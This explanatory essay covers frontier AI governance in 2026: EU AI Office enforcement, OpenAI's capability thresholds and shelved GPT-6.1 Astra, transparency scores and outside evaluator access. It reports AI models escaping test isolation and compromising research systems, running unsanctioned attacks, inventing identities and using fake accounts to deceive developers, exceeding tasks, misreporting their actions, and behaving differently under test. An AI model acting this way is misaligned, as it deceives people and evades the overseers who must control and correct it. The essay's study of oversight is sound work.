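The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published either no summary of their training data or one with little detail.

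OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily provided documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

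Outsiders could not have answered most of these questions by using the models. The number of times an agent has broken out of a test, for example, has to come from company records. The legal power to demand those records is important because a company that volunteers documents also decides what to leave out. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can receive another, and then a fine if it still doesn't respond.

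The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent was being tested when it escaped. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the AI Office's authority. The Commission could reply that the Code commits signatories to managing a model's risks throughout its lifecycle, including before release. But if the lawyers are right, the EU's documentation duties would not apply to the period when these models did damage.

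Staffing may limit the AI Office too. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, puts the number working on AI safety at 40. However capable these people are, they have to follow every leading developer at once. Mätzler mentions two inexpensive sources of help that the AI Office has set up, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on the models.

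### How a capability threshold works

A developer can set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, even though it can't list every harmful thing a general-purpose model might do. These thresholds work like the conditional approvals that bank validators give, except that the developer usually sets the condition for itself.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of both California's law and the EU Code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For cyberattacks it describes three tiers:

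| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help comparable to public sources, or assist attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

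OpenAI then runs automated tests and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. These tests only approximate the real danger. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can break into a typical well-protected network at least half the time. It tries ten test networks, and the model gets into three. This result doesn't rule out that level of ability, because a model with an even chance at each network would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests. If the developer instead raises the alarm at two successes, it would miss such a model only about 1% of the time, but it would also raise more false alarms about weaker models.

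OpenAI adds safety margins for this reason, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. After an alarm, it looks at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. It then decides whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and records its reasons. It promises not to deploy the model until the safeguards do.

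The weak point of OpenAI's framework is the word "acceptable", because the framework doesn't set a number for acceptable risk. OpenAI also calls its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment". Two careful people could therefore read the same results and disagree about whether to release the model.

OpenAI's Astra shows the procedure in practice. In August 2026 the company warned that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its older Preparedness Framework. It paused its largest planned round of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety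 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the end of the month.

So the threshold delayed training and led to some expensive protection, which is more than many of the documents in the earlier cases achieved. But OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework while it assessed the model. It had good reason to, since the Hugging Face hack had exposed gaps in its controls. Still, a company that can rewrite its rules during a test could also weaken them. California's law reduces that danger by requiring large developers to publish any important change to their frameworks, with the reasons, within 30 days.

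### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

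This followed the same pattern of tests, a standard and a decision, but the standard concerned the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. GPT-6 Astra could already carry out serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI had released it with safeguards. A skilled model that stays within its task is much less dangerous than one that doesn't. OpenAI's framework has tiers for loss of control, but they describe abilities, such as evading monitors, and set no limit on how often a model may deceive its users. The company calls most of these tiers exploratory.

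Outsiders could check very little of OpenAI's account:

| Claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not release the model in October | By looking at what it sells |
| The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations | Only with OpenAI's results or access to the model |
| It fell short of OpenAI's standard | Only with the standard, and proof that OpenAI set it before the tests |
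| Later versions are safer | By testing those versions, though not by comparing them with GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is evidence that the tests went badly, because the company gave up a release just before its annual developer conference and users threatened to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points to signs that investors react badly to safety concerns. A company is therefore unlikely to invent such a result for publicity, though some people will suspect this.

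OpenAI's choice of pass mark is much harder to judge. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which people were already using. By Jackson's account, that model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. If GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's tests and GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the public would need to know both scores and the pass mark to judge whether the pass mark was sensible.

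The disclosure laws don't fill this gap because they mostly take effect when a developer releases a model. California's report on a new model is due at release, and the EU's model report generally is too, so a model kept inside the company requires neither. California's summary of risks from internal use might cover such a model, but developers send it to a state office, not to the public.

A model can do harm without going on sale. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, with safeguards reduced so that staff could see the full extent of their abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research systems.

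OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings surprises. But it is right about the timing, since a document that an engineer must finish before training continues can prevent an accident that one due at release may only describe.

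### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures how much developers tell the public. It gives each developer up to 100 points, one for each question on which its disclosures are good enough. The questions cover how the developer built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it.

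| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 was due in large part to the researchers' method. They asked developers to submit reports about themselves, and each developer disclosed new information on an average of almost 17 of the 100 questions. This suggests companies had been withholding many facts out of habit, since they disclosed them when asked.

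The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers revised the questions, adding some on how developers acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Lower scores on harder questions don't necessarily mean that developers disclosed less, but the researchers still concluded that transparency had deteriorated. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and what happens once people use their models. The large frontier developers mostly scored in the middle, perhaps because that is enough to avoid embarrassment and a higher score would attract few customers.

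The index counts only public information, so it would not reflect any improvement in what companies tell the AI Office. It also awards points for disclosure regardless of content, so a company can earn the same point for disclosing weak safety tests as for disclosing thorough ones.

### Why the developer's own tests are not enough

Nearly all these documents rest on tests that the developer designed, ran and interpreted. Lying would be risky under California's law, but a developer can get a reassuring result without lying. A team that spends two days trying to make a model attack a network will usually find less than one that spends two months, yet both could truthfully report that the model failed. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (2026), OpenAI's published report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes more signs of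 such recognition.

In November 2026 several organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders about the AI Act. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' "self-declarations", and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results for itself.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for giving evaluators deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An evaluator with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Rare faults are hard to find this way. If a model misbehaves on one question in a million, an evaluator who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of seeing it misbehave.

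With white-box access, an evaluator can also examine and alter the model's internal workings. She can search for faults directly by calculating which changes to a question push the model towards a harmful answer. She can also retrain the model briefly. Suppose a model refuses to answer 100 questions about making a toxin, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it has learned to decline. If it answers 80 of them correctly after a little retraining, it already had the knowledge, and anyone who stole the model could extract it in the same way.

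Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training methods, data and the results of internal tests. Even evaluators with the deepest access to a model need this documentation, because without it they may waste weeks repeating tests the developer has already run, or fail to look where its staff have found problems.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both models took over its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without help. The institute considers this support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The conditions favoured the models, since the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. But the result is still much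 better evidence than the developer's word alone, because an organisation that doesn't sell the models reached the same conclusion.

Governments and companies are now giving evaluators more access to AI models. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets rules for how providers must open their models to the Commission's evaluators and how the Commission chooses independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that these evaluations can extend to source code. In November OpenAI invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how they examine whether its models do what people intend and how well its safeguards and monitoring work.

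Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside tests for frontier developers, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would give evaluators time to finish their work and someone other than the developer the power to act on what they find. Jackson argues for that outside power in particular, since rivals may be less cautious than OpenAI was about GPT-6.1 Astra.

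### Objections to outside access

Security is the most serious objection. A frontier model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can remove the safeguards and run the model elsewhere. Every additional person with access makes theft a little more likely. Casper and colleagues answer that evaluators don't need their own copy. They can work on the developer's premises or through a connection that lets them run experiments without downloading the model, and they can sign contracts with penalties for leaks. OpenAI's embedded assessors work in a secure environment on site. These measures address most of the danger, but the developer still controls the building, the computers and who gets access.

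Companies also want to keep trade secrets, and some results are too dangerous to publish in full. A precise account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone make one. These are good reasons to give the details only to a regulator or an approved evaluator, but they don't justify withholding everything. A company can publish the number of tests, the pass mark and the result without describing the pathogen. The EU's regulation on evaluations includes rules to protect confidential information, so the Commission can examine it without publishing it.

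Another objection is that the proposals would suit the companies making them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. This is plausible because a fixed testing cost would be a greater burden on smaller companies. If outside tests cost $5 million per model, testing one model would take 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, 1% for one with $500 million, and all of it for a start-up with $5 million.

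The state laws limit this problem by placing their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so a small but well-funded company could exceed it. But few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, and those that can are also able to pay for tests. A rule can also be good even if companies benefit from it. For example, safety rules that keep careless airlines from flying benefit both passengers and competing airlines.

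Capture can also happen less visibly, through the evaluators. An organisation that depends on a company's invitation has a reason to soften its findings so that it is invited back, and its staff may hope for a job at the company. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors address this with disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and procedures for disputes and publication. But OpenAI chose these assessors, whereas bank examiners don't need the bank's invitation. A regulator could remove much of the pressure by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers.
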